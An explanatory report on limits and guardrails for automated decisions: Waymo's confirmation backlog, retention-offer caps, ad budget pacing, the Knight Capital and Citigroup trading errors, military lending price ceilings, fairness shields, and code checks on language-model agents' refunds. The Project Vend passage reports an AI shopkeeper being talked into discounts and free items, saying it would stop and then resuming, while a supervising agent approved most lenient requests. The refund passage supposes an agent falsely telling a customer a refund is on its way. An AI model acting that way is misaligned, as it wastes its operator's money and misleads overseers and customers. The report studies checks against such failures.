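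Requiring a car to wait for human confirmation can fail when too many cars ask at once, as happened to Waymo in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes first ask the company's remote staff to confirm that they have understood the situation. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in these requests had caused a backlog. Cars waited in the road for answers and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

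Each car was following a cautious rule that works well for one car at one broken light but can cause long delays across a fleet. In a hypothetical case, ten staff who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute. If 300 cars send requests at almost the same time, the last will wait about 15 minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. The requests arrive together because they have the same cause, so staffing for an ordinary day would not prevent such delays.

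Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests. This reduces the load during power cuts, but a flood or an earthquake could produce the same rush of requests. A more general safeguard would limit the number of cars waiting for an answer at any one time. As the number approached the limit, the company would stop sending cars into the affected area, and those already there would park at the kerb before they reached a junction. A single car can't enforce this limit because it has no information about how many others are waiting.

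## Budget and trading limits

Most business limits, like a cap on the number of waiting cars, apply to a total. One unnecessary discount or bad share purchase costs little, but software can make thousands of these mistakes before anyone notices.

### The offer cap in numbers

Suppose a shop has 100,000 users and caps retention offers at 10% of users a week, or 10,000 offers. In a normal week it sends 8,000 at $20 each, which costs $160,000. Then a data fault like the one in the churn case inflates the scores, and offers rise by 22% to 9,760. The extra 1,760 offers cost $35,200, but the cap doesn't stop them because the total is still 240 below it.

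A limit on weekly change does catch the rise. If the shop allows an increase of at most 15% on the previous week, the limit is 9,200. But if the fault continues and the shop sends 9,760 offers again the next week, the change is zero, so the limit permits all of them. The shop can avoid this by comparing each week with the last week that somebody checked.

The change limit also misses slow growth. Offers that rise by 5% a week never trigger it, but the cap takes effect when they pass 10,000 in the fifth week.

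If the shop has only the cap and a second rise of 22% follows the first, the decision policy selects about 11,907 customers. The cap removes 1,907 of them and holds spending at $200,000 instead of about $238,000.

### Choosing whom to cut

The shop still has to decide which 1,907 customers to leave out. The fault has corrupted the churn scores, so ranking customers by score and keeping the top 10,000 would be unreliable.

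To compare the options, suppose that 8,000 of the 11,907 customers are likely to leave and that the other 3,907 qualify only because of the fault. An offer to someone in the first group brings in $30 on average, a gain of $10 after the $20 discount. An offer to someone in the second group loses the full $20.

| Method | Offers to customers likely to leave | Unnecessary offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
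| Rank by score, if the fault raised scores slightly | 8,000 | 2,000 | +$40,000 |
| Rank by score, if the fault put the wrong customers at the top | 6,093 | 3,907 | −$17,210 |
| Choose at random | 6,719 | 3,281 | +$1,570 |
| Reuse last week's list, if nobody's situation has changed | 8,000 | 1,760 | +$44,800 |
| Pause all offers | 0 | 0 | $0 |

Whether ranking helps depends on the fault. If every score rises a little, the wrongly selected customers only just qualify, so they rank lowest and the cap removes them first. But if the fault deletes nearly all the recorded visits of certain customers, such as those with a new version of the app, they appear to have stopped shopping and rank highest. The cap then removes people who need an offer. Sending all 11,907 offers would have gained $1,860, so the cap combined with ranking leaves the shop worse off than no cap, even though it limits spending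 as intended.

Random selection gives about the same result whatever the fault did to the ranking. It also creates a fair comparison group, so the shop can later check whether the customers left out at random were more likely to leave. The figure for last week's list is too high because everyone on it has just had a discount. Reusing the list is worthwhile only if at least two-thirds of those customers still need another discount. A pause makes sense when the team expects to repair the data within days, but it gives up the $80,000 a normal week would bring.

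### Why the shop also needs a minimum

A fault can also push the scores down. If the software counts every visit twice, customers look more active than they are, and offers might fall from 8,000 to 3,000. This drop triggers neither the cap nor a limit on increases. On the same figures, the shop misses $50,000 a week in gains, more than the $35,200 wasted by the first 22% rise. People are also less likely to notice, because the marketing budget looks fine and customers don't complain about discounts they didn't know about.

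Advertising platforms have the same problem. According to *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (2026), a platform that holds back an advertiser's bids too aggressively leaves part of the budget unspent, which is a loss to both the advertiser and the platform.

### Budget pacing in online advertising

Websites sell much of their advertising space in automated auctions, often one for each page view. If an advertiser's software bids the full value of every ad until the day's budget is gone, a hard stop keeps spending within the limit but may take effect before noon. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (2017) gives the example of a bidder who could win any auction in a series but can afford only the first six, and so misses later ones that may be better. *Real-time Bidding for Online Advertising* (2013) found that people in its data were most likely to respond to an ad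 in the evening.

Budget pacing spreads a campaign's spending over the day. According to *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (Afiouni and Kroer, 2026), platforms often combine a spending plan with a controller that keeps spending close to the plan. A simple plan from *Real Time Bid Optimization with Smooth Budget Delivery in Online Advertising* (2013) gives each remaining period an equal share of the money left. With $60 and six hours remaining, the next hour gets $10. If the campaign spends $16 in that hour, $44 remains for five hours, so the following hour gets $8.80.

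The controller multiplies every bid by a pacing multiplier between 0 and 1, which it lowers when spending is above the plan and raises when spending is below. Many platforms use second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid. In these auctions, the multiplier also limits the advertiser to the ads with the most value relative to their price. With a multiplier of α, an advertiser bids αv for an ad worth v and wins if αv is greater than the runner-up's bid p, or equivalently if v/p > 1/α. At α = 0.5, the advertiser buys only ads worth more than twice their price.

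Apparaju, Niu and Qi (2025), in *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing*, describe an update rule that they tested at the social media company Snap. At regular intervals, the software calculates the relative error

E = (planned spending rate − actual rate) / planned rate.

It then multiplies the old multiplier by 1 + s if E is positive, or 1 − s if E is negative. The step s is larger for larger errors. Suppose the plan is to spend $100 an hour and the campaign is spending $130. The error E is −0.3, and if the step for an error of that size is 5%, a multiplier of 0.60 falls to 0.57.

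The size of the step affects how well the rule works. In live tests on campaigns with small budgets, the first version of the rule increased the gap between planned and actual spending by 88% compared with Snap's existing system, because the multiplier kept overshooting. Averaging the spending over the last 20 updates increased the gap by 173%, because the corrections came too late. Smaller steps reduced the gap by 13%, but some campaigns then took nearly half a day to settle. A controller that slow can't respond in time to a sudden jump in spending, so it also needs a hard spending limit.

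Controllers also affect one another, because one advertiser's bid can set the price that another pays. Afiouni and Kroer prove that, in their model, the multipliers settle at a single stable set of values if each kind of ad attracts enough comparable bidders. They expect that the multipliers could be unstable where one advertiser easily outbids its rivals.

Pacing can hide drift in the model that predicts clicks. Software typically bids the value of a click multiplied by its predicted probability. If the model starts to overestimate every probability by 20%, the pacing controller cuts all bids by a sixth, which returns them to their old level, so no harm is done. But if the model overestimates the probabilities for only one kind of ad, the campaign buys too many of that kind while still spending what it planned.

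### What a platform's spending limits guarantee

Google's *About spending limits* describes two limits for most advertising campaigns. An advertiser never pays more than twice the average daily budget in one day, or 30.4 times that budget in a month. (There are 30.4 days in an average month.) With a budget of $10 a day, the limits are $20 and $304. Some campaigns in which advertisers pay only for results, such as sales, have no daily limit.

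The guarantee applies to the advertiser's bill. Google's systems are supposed to stop showing ads at the limit, but they sometimes detect the excess too late. In Google's example, a campaign with a $20 daily limit receives $23 worth of clicks, so the advertiser pays $20 and Google covers the other $3. This protects the advertiser even when the count is late, but only because the harm is purely financial and Google has agreed to pay for it.

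The limits are also loose enough that an advertiser can spend far more than usual without exceeding them. Before June 2026, a campaign with a budget of $100 a day that ran only from Monday to Thursday typically spent about $1,700 a month, according to PPC Land's *Google Ads budget pacing with ad scheduling*. Its monthly limit was $3,040. On 1 June, Google changed its pacing software to try to spend up to the monthly limit, however few days the ads run. Search Engine Land's *Google changes budget pacing rules for scheduled campaigns* notes that the daily and monthly caps stayed the same, so the campaign could now spend 79% more without breaking either. An advertiser who had relied on the schedule to keep costs down needed to lower the budget.

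### Checks before a trade

Stock trading needs stricter limits because an order can go through in a fraction of a second and the broker can't easily reverse it. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. Its Rule 15c3-5, published as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), covers firms with direct access to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection.

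A broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to stop orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset total credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because they duplicate others or their price or size is outside set bounds. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The regulation lets the firm choose the numerical limits, as do the UN rules for driverless cars.

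The SEC and two British regulators have published detailed accounts of what happened when such controls failed at Knight Capital and Citigroup. Knight's software ran obsolete code, and a Citigroup trader typed a number into the wrong box. Neither case involved a drifted model, but both are relevant because a limit on orders has to stop a bad order whatever produced it.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician updating the router in July 2012 missed one of its eight servers. On 1 August, new orders activated a function on that server which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had originally stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code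 that counted the shares and hadn't retested the function.

The server therefore kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

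Knight already had a $2 million limit on the account that received these trades. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they exceeded the limit in about a second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to the router, so the orders continued. Staff monitored positions with a separate tool that gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them. Senior employees saw the account growing but couldn't quickly find the cause, because the account also held trades from other sources.

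Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made the problem worse, because those servers then ran the old function too.

The SEC found that Knight could also have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A rule that the router may never buy more shares than the customer ordered would have needed no dollar threshold, and it would have caught the fault at the first surplus trade.

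Knight had an earlier, smaller accident that was closer to a data fault. In October 2011, one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million when the market opened. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader checked the total, but the field relied on a price feed that was unavailable. The software used a price of −1 instead and displayed minus 58 million, which the trader took for the expected figure.

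The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) traces what happened to the order at each stage.

| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system | Stopped $248 billion |
| Soft warnings in the order system | The trader overrode them, and $196 billion went on |
| First checks in the trading system | Stopped seven orders, leaving $189 billion |
| Checks during trading | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
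| Sales before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The order system displayed 711 warnings in a single window that showed 18 at a time, and the trader could dismiss the soft warnings without scrolling down. A second window then showed the total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The most important missing control was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. London had a hard limit of $2 billion on each stock, but the basket contained 349 stocks, so this limit alone would have allowed a basket worth $698 billion. Citigroup later lowered the limit per stock to $250 million, which would still allow a basket of about $87 billion.

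London did have a soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket. Like the trader's own check, it failed because the software had no market data to calculate the basket's value. The limit failed open, so instead of stopping the order, the software added a line at the bottom of the 711 warnings stating that the total was unavailable.

Slow execution prevented a much larger loss. The trading software split the orders into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, much as budget pacing spreads out an advertiser's spending. This gave the trader time to notice the mistake and cancel the orders after about 14 minutes. Even so, the sales coincided with a brief fall of just over 4% in a major European share index, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two British regulators fined the bank a total of about £61.6 million.

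### When the unusual decision is the right one

Caps also block profitable decisions that happen to be unusual. If a competitor starts a big sale, all 11,907 of the shop's customers may really be about to leave, and cutting 1,907 offers would cost the shop $19,070 in missed gains. If the surge comes from a data fault and the shop cuts only unnecessary offers, the cap saves $38,140. On these figures, the cap pays for itself only if fewer than two in three surges are genuine. For cheap decisions that are easy to correct later, the choice is close, and an alert may be better than a block.

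The balance is different in trading, where one mistake can bankrupt a firm. A missed trade costs only the profit it would have made, but Knight's error cost $460 million in less than an hour. A hard limit can be set far above normal order sizes and still prevent the worst errors. A $1 billion cap on Citigroup's whole basket would have let the trader sell 17 times the intended amount, but it would have rejected the entire $444 billion order.

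A firm can also set a soft limit, above its normal level of business but below the hard limit, and require approval to exceed it. The shop loses little if the head of marketing takes a day to approve extra offers. But a trader whose opportunity lasts a few seconds would miss it while waiting, so a firm that wants to make such trades has to approve a higher limit in advance. The person placing the order should not be the one who approves it, because they may repeat their mistake, as Citigroup's trader did when confirming the $196 billion.

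Firms also have good reasons to loosen limits when conditions change, but they need to tighten them again afterward. In March 2020, when prices were moving sharply at the start of the pandemic, Citigroup raised the price move at which one of its checks suspended trading in a stock from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new figure until after the mistaken order two years later, when the check suspended only eight orders. The PRA also found that traders in another part of the firm had changed a maximum order value 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. The shop's rule avoids the first problem because any increase in the cap expires after seven days.

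## Legal and company limits on decisions about customers

A company can't raise a legal limit when conditions change, as it can its own spending cap. The US Military Lending Act sets one for active-duty members of the armed forces and their spouses. Lenders can't charge them more than 36% a year on credit cards, payday loans and most instalment loans, according to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guide *You have rights under the Military Lending Act*. Mortgages are exempt, and so are car loans if the lender can repossess the car.

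### A ceiling on the price of a loan

Suppose a lender uses a risk model to set interest rates and charges everyone a $50 application fee. A soldier wants to borrow $1,000 and repay it all after a year. The right interest rate for her is 22%, but the model has drifted and overestimates her risk, so the software sets the rate at 34%. A guardrail that compares the model's rate with 36% would let this loan through. But the soldier pays the fee at the start, so she really has the use of only $950, and the total cost is

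(340 + 50) / 950 ≈ 41% a year.

The legal limit applies to this total. Lawyers on The Consumer Finance Podcast's *MLA and SCRA 102* (2026) advise lenders to ask "36% of what?" when they design a loan. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the total includes interest, most application and participation fees, credit insurance, and add-on products sold with the loan. The lender can't reuse the annual percentage rate printed on its contracts, because the military rate includes charges that the ordinary one leaves out, according to Federal Reserve examination procedures. The same fee also raises the annual rate more on a shorter loan. If the soldier borrowed the same $1,000 for three months, the $50 fee would bring the annual rate to about 57%.

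When the guardrail finds a price of 41%, it can lower the price, decline the loan or refer the application to a person. The best choice depends on whether the model is wrong. The table assumes that, if the risk is real, the lender needs the full $390 in charges to cover its costs and expected losses.

| Response | If the model has drifted | If the risk is real |
|---|---|---|
| Waive the fee, for a total of 34% | The soldier pays $340 instead of the correct $270 | The lender loses $50 on average |
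| Decline | A borrower who qualified at 28% gets no loan | The lender avoids a loss |
| Refer to a person | The reviewer can restore the 28% price | The lender declines after a delay |

Waiving the fee makes the loan legal but leaves the soldier paying too much. The CFPB confirms that lenders can also legally refuse a loan that would cost more than 36%. But if the drift lasts a month, the lender may turn away many service members who should have qualified.

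A loan application can usually wait a day, so referral to a reviewer is the best response for a lender whose prices normally run from 20% to 30%. A price of 41% there is more likely to result from a fault than from an unusually risky customer. The reviewer needs the applicant's records and a second estimate of the risk, because the drifted score alone would make the price look justified. A lender that often charges close to 36% would refer too many cases, so it needs an automatic response for most of them.

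Lenders need to check credit cards against the limit in every billing cycle. Suppose a card charges 2% interest a month and $5 for credit insurance. On a balance of $1,000, the charges come to $25, or 30% a year. If the customer pays the balance down to $200, they come to $9, or 54% a year, although neither the model nor the interest rate has changed. The lender can fix this by cutting the insurance charge to $2 for that month. According to a question-and-answer page on BankersOnline, lenders may waive charges at the end of a cycle to stay within the limit.

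The guardrail also has to consider card fees together. A lender can leave a reasonable fee, such as one for foreign transactions, out of the total. But if the lender also charges interest and an unreasonable cash-advance fee in the same billing cycle, it must include the foreign-transaction fee in the total.

The software must also identify which applicants are protected. A lender can look the applicant up in a Defense Department database or use a national credit report, and the law treats the result as conclusive if the lender keeps a record of it. The lender must check around the time of the application, because the regulation forbids it to search the database later to find out whether an existing customer was protected when the loan began. If the database is offline, the lender can apply the 36% ceiling to everyone until it works again.

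Some price limits take effect after the lending decision. The Servicemembers Civil Relief Act caps interest at 6% on loans taken out before the borrower entered military service. A borrower may request the cap six months after service began, when the lender has already collected payments at the old rate. No check on the original loan could have prevented those payments, so the software has to recalculate them from the date when protection started. According to the podcast, federal regulators also expect the lender to offer the customer a cash refund.

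### Fairness shields

A price ceiling applies to each loan separately, but a lender can discover unequal treatment of two groups only by comparing many decisions. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) extends the shields that engineers use for machines to decisions about people. The shield receives a model's recommendation to accept or reject each applicant, then makes the final decision using only the applicant's group, the recommendation and the penalty for changing it.

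The simplest measure of unfairness that the shield can limit is the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates:

| accepted_a / applicants_a − accepted_b / applicants_b | ≤ κ,

where κ is the largest gap allowed, such as 10 percentage points. This measure is called demographic parity. Another measure, equal opportunity, compares acceptance rates only among applicants who deserved to be accepted, such as those who would have repaid a loan. It is harder to use in lending because a lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

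Acceptance rates mean little after two or three applicants, so the shield enforces the limit on the gap in acceptance rates at a horizon, a fixed number of decisions such as 100. Most earlier methods keep the gap small on average, but it can still be large in a particular batch of 100. The shield guarantees that the limit is met for every batch.

Each change to a recommendation carries a penalty. The penalty can be the same for everyone, or higher when the model is more confident, so that the shield tends to change borderline cases. The shield is designed to meet the limit with the lowest total penalty, without information about who will apply next.

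It solves this problem by working backwards from the horizon. Let v be the lowest expected cost of all the changes still to come. At the horizon, v is zero if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it isn't. At every earlier point,

v = the average, over possible next applicants, of min{v if the shield follows the model, c + v if it changes the decision},

where c is the cost of the change. The infinite cost keeps the shield from making any decision after which an unlucky series of applicants could make the limit impossible to meet.

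Suppose the horizon is nine applicants and the limit is 40 points. After seven applicants, the shield has accepted three of four from group a and one of three from group b. The eighth applicant is from group b, and the model recommends rejection.

If the shield rejects the eighth applicant, the acceptance rates are 75% for group a and 25% for group b. It can still meet the limit, but it will have to overrule the model if the model recommends accepting a ninth applicant from group a or rejecting one from group b. If the chance of this is 50% and overruling the model would cost 3, the expected cost of rejecting the eighth applicant is 1.5. If the shield accepts the eighth applicant instead, the rates are 75% and 50%, and any decision on the ninth will meet the limit. The shield therefore accepts the eighth applicant if overruling the model now costs less than 1.5, and otherwise rejects them.

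The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of decisions, but the calculation needs only four counts: the applicants and acceptances in each group. Cano and colleagues could therefore compute a shield for 100 decisions in about a second.

The calculation uses a forecast of future applicants and recommendations, and drift can make that forecast wrong. The shield may then make more changes than necessary, or more expensive ones, but it still meets the limit as long as the forecast gave every kind of applicant some chance of appearing.

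Cano and colleagues tested shields on four public datasets, including one on German credit applicants, with five training methods. Without a shield, the models broke the demographic parity limit in 44% of cases and the equal opportunity limit in 65%, but they never broke either limit with a shield.

With a limit of 10 points, demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than 9% in every test, and often by less than 2%. Equal opportunity reduced it by 52% to 60% on the German credit data, far too much for a working lender.

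Guaranteeing the limit for every batch can also force strange decisions when one group is small. If 99 applicants come from group a and the last one from group b, group b's acceptance rate can only be 0% or 100%. With a limit of 10 percentage points, the shield must have accepted either at most 10% or at least 90% of group a, however good the applicants were. Cano and colleagues expect such extreme imbalances to be rare.

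Meeting the limit in every quarter doesn't guarantee meeting it over the year, as the invented figures below show.

| Period | Group a accepted | Group b accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 0 points |
| Second quarter | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 0 points |
| Both quarters | 82 of 100 (82%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 64 points |

A shield can allow for this by recalculating its plan from all past decisions at the start of each period. In tests over ten periods, this version met the limit every time. Repeating the same shield in each period met the demographic parity limit in about 96% of cases.

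### Whether a lender may change decisions by group

A fairness shield may accept one applicant and reject another because they belong to different groups, even if their finances and the model's recommendations are the same. If the groups are defined by race or sex, this looks like the discrimination that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids. An applicant would have an obvious complaint if the shield rejected them after the model had recommended accepting them.

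Federal rules moved further against such methods in 2026. In April, the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July, that removes disparate impact from the regulation that implements the act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Disparate impact is the idea that a neutral policy can be discriminatory because of its effects. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lenders use to offer credit to disadvantaged groups. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that companies lending for profit can no longer use certain protected characteristics to decide who qualifies for these programmes. In August, seven federal agencies withdrew guidance that had encouraged them, according to Volkova's *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*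 (2026).

These changes give a lender less legal reason to equalise acceptance rates and make it riskier to change individual decisions for that purpose. But the law isn't settled. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a lawsuit against the rule on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It is the second such case, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

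One reply is that leaving the model alone isn't neutral either, because a drifted model may already be rejecting one group for no good reason. This is a strong argument for repairing the model, but that can be done without using an applicant's group in decisions. Cano and colleagues suggest that the shield could adjust recommendations before a human expert makes the decision, but the objection would still apply because the expert would receive advice that depends on the applicant's group.

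A better reply is that the groups don't have to be legally protected ones. In one of Cano and colleagues' examples, a company in a bilingual country needs a customer-service team with a balance of speakers of both languages. It needs those language skills to serve its customers, which is a reason to consider them that is unrelated to correcting bias.

A lender can also use the measure as an alarm. If the gap in acceptance rates approaches the limit, staff look for a faulty input or an unfair rule, and the software does not change individual decisions. The lender gives up the guarantee that the gap will stay within the limit, but this use is safer for American lenders while the courts consider the new rule.

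### Refunds and discounts by language-model agents

Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which act for the company as well as talk to customers. To issue a refund, for example, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, with details such as the order number and the amount. Ordinary software then carries out the request.

Most companies rent the model from a provider. When the provider updates it, the agent may behave differently even if the company changes nothing, which is a form of upstream drift. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked models with the same names the same 68 questions about a set of rules in March and April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 61 correct answers to 67, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. The fall could be due to chance, but the improvement probably isn't, because Opus had failed seven of the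 questions on all ten attempts in March. A third model, GPT-5.3, was no longer available in April, so a company that relied on it would have had to switch.

A refund limit can survive such changes if ordinary code checks it between the tool call and the payment. In simplified form, the check might be:

```
function check_refund(order_number, amount, customer):
    order = read_from_order_database(order_number)
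    if order.customer != customer:                 block
    if amount <= 0:                                block
    if amount > order.paid - order.refunded:       block
    if order.refunded + amount > 200:              ask a person
    otherwise:                                     allow
```

The check takes the customer's identity from the login and the amount paid from the order database, so it doesn't depend on the model's account of the conversation. If a customer paid €35 and the agent requests a €180 refund, a simple €200 cap would allow it, but this check blocks it because the refund is larger than the payment. As with the offer cap, the code must record each refund in the same step as the check.

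If the code blocks a refund, it should send the reason back to the agent. Otherwise the agent may tell the customer that the money is on its way.

The same pattern works for discounts and bookings. For a discount, the code can compare the final price with what the shop paid for the item. For a hotel booking, it can compare the dates and price with those the customer confirmed on screen.

### AgentSpec

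*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the main example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to "Bob", which usually means the user's son but could mean a new colleague. The trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation.

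A rule can also stop the agent, carry out an action chosen in advance, or prompt the model for another answer. The last option is the weakest for enforcing a hard limit, because the new answer may also be bad and the software would have to check it too.

AgentSpec works with LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents. It can intervene before the agent acts, after the agent receives a result, and when the agent finishes. Wang and colleagues say developers could add the same checks to Microsoft's AutoGen by intercepting the function that handles tool calls. In both toolkits, a company can therefore apply its rules without retraining the model.

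The largest test used 750 risky instructions to an agent that writes and runs computer code. Wang and colleagues report that their rules caught more than 90% of the unsafe programs. In the detailed results, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79%. The share rises to 91% after excluding 58 unflagged attempts in which the code didn't contain the flaw the agent had been asked for.

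The rules also intervened in some harmless cases. Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 flagged programs, judged 58 harmless, and let them run. In a separate test with a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 59% to 54%.

Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so these results show that the checks work when somebody has foreseen the danger. They didn't test refunds or money transfers. The checks took less than 3 milliseconds on average, for an agent that needed about 25 seconds to finish a coding task.

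Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code, but some were too narrow or too broad. One rule protected only the sensitive files named in the examples. Another, meant to prevent dangerous spills, banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. A person should review such rules before a company uses them.

### An AI shopkeeper

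In 2025, the AI company Anthropic had an agent, a version of its Claude model nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop with real customers in its San Francisco office. Employees talked Claudius into giving out discount codes and free items, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. After an employee questioned the discounts, Claudius said it would end them but was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the company used newer models and added a second agent as chief executive, whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it denied. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though each meant losing the full price of an item.

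The shop needed a single limit on the value of everything it gave away, including discounts, refunds, credits and free items, because a limit on discounts alone would have missed this shift.

The second agent was also a poor check on the first because both used the same underlying model and, Anthropic concluded, shared many of the same blind spots. The chief executive told Claudius not to price anything below a 50% margin, but this was only an instruction in a message. Code at the checkout could have enforced a minimum price based on each item's recorded cost, whatever either agent decided.

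Fixed procedures helped more. Anthropic told Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request, and gave it a record of what each item had cost. Claudius also couldn't pay suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase. By the end, the shop had few loss-making weeks. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the trial, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

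Some mistakes would have been hard to foresee. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. A rule that let the office snack shop's agent make only a few listed kinds of transaction, such as ordinary sales and refunds, would have blocked the contract even if nobody had thought of onion futures when writing it.

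### Whether a model should judge compliance

A list of permitted transactions is easy to put into code, but many legal rules have exceptions within exceptions, so a company might prefer to give a language model the full text and ask whether an action complies. Simpson and colleagues at Aethis tested how well models do this. Aethis sells a competing approach in which a language model drafts the rules once and ordinary logic software then applies them.

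One of their tests uses an invented law on spacecraft crews. An applicant needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, and anyone with at least 1,000 hours is always exempt. As a logical rule, the applicant qualifies if

(hours ≥ 500 and licence) or (age ≥ 60 and not orbital) or hours ≥ 1,000.

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore qualifies. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each rejected this applicant on all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 answered correctly every time.

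Asking Opus the same question repeatedly and taking a majority vote wouldn't have helped, because it kept giving the same wrong answers. More explicit instructions lowered its accuracy from 90% to 65%. When Simpson and colleagues told it to consider each exemption separately, it wrongly rejected four applicants instead of seven, but it wrongly accepted 20 others.

Models have since improved. By April, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 answered every question correctly in a test of 74 insurance cases. On 20 harder cases, one configuration of GPT-5.4 made no mistakes and three other configurations made one or two each. Newer models will probably do better, so low accuracy is no longer the main argument against using a model as the judge.

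The stronger argument is that a model's answers can change after a company has tested it. Code gives the same answer to the same input until someone edits it, so the company can test it once and keep a record of every later change. A model update can introduce new errors even when no one has edited the code. If the agent and the judge use the same model, the update can affect both at once, as with Claudius and its chief executive.

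The comparison with Aethis's own software needs some caution because the main test counted the answers from the software's hand-written rules as correct, so the software was certain to score 100% on the 225 cases. Results from LegalBench, an independent set of legal questions, are better evidence. Across 949 of its cases, the software was more accurate than each of three leading models, by up to 41 percentage points on some tasks.

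Code can also apply a wrong rule without error. Simpson and colleagues say they guarantee only that the rules are executed correctly, not that somebody found the right law and translated it correctly. They rely on experts to write test cases that each set of rules must pass before use.

A model can still help with parts of the check that code can't do, such as reading a customer's message or judging from a photograph whether a vase arrived broken. If the model misreads the photograph, the check may approve a refund the customer wasn't owed. But the refund won't be more than the customer paid, because that part of the check uses the order database.

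Vague legal terms need a similar division of work. The military lending rules exempt card fees only if they are "reasonable". The regulation counts a fee as reasonable if it is no higher than the average that at least five large card issuers charge for a similar service. Code can approve fees that pass this numerical test. A higher fee may also be reasonable, depending on the card's features, so the lender can send those cases to a lawyer.

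## When the guardrail's own inputs and thresholds drift

A guardrail can apply its rule correctly and still allow a dangerous action if the numbers it puts into the rule are wrong. In the earlier following-distance example, a car travelling at 25 m/s behind one travelling at 20 m/s needed a gap of at least 72.25 m. The rear car gets the front car's speed from a perception model, which can drift like any other model. If the model estimates 23 m/s instead of 20 m/s, the front car's calculated stopping distance rises from 25 m to 33.1 m. The required gap falls to about 64.2 m, so the guardrail approves a gap 8 m too short. If the front car then brakes as hard as the rule assumes it might, the rear car hits it at about 8 m/s (29 km/h).

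An error in the other direction does less harm. A reading of 17 m/s would raise the required gap to 79.2 m, which only makes the car keep a longer distance. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that engineers should count a sensing error as a failure only if it affects the car's ability to follow its safety rules. This criterion helps them decide which errors to look for first, although a car that brakes for no reason can also cause a crash.

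### What the rule reads

How much a guardrail can promise depends on where its numbers come from.

| What the rule reads | Example | What it can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Only the action | No refund exceeds €200 | The limit holds however badly the models drift |
| Facts measured independently of the model | No refund exceeds what the customer paid, according to the order database | The limit holds as long as the measurement is right |
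| Model estimates | The gap to the car in front is long enough | The limit holds only if the estimation error stays within a known bound |

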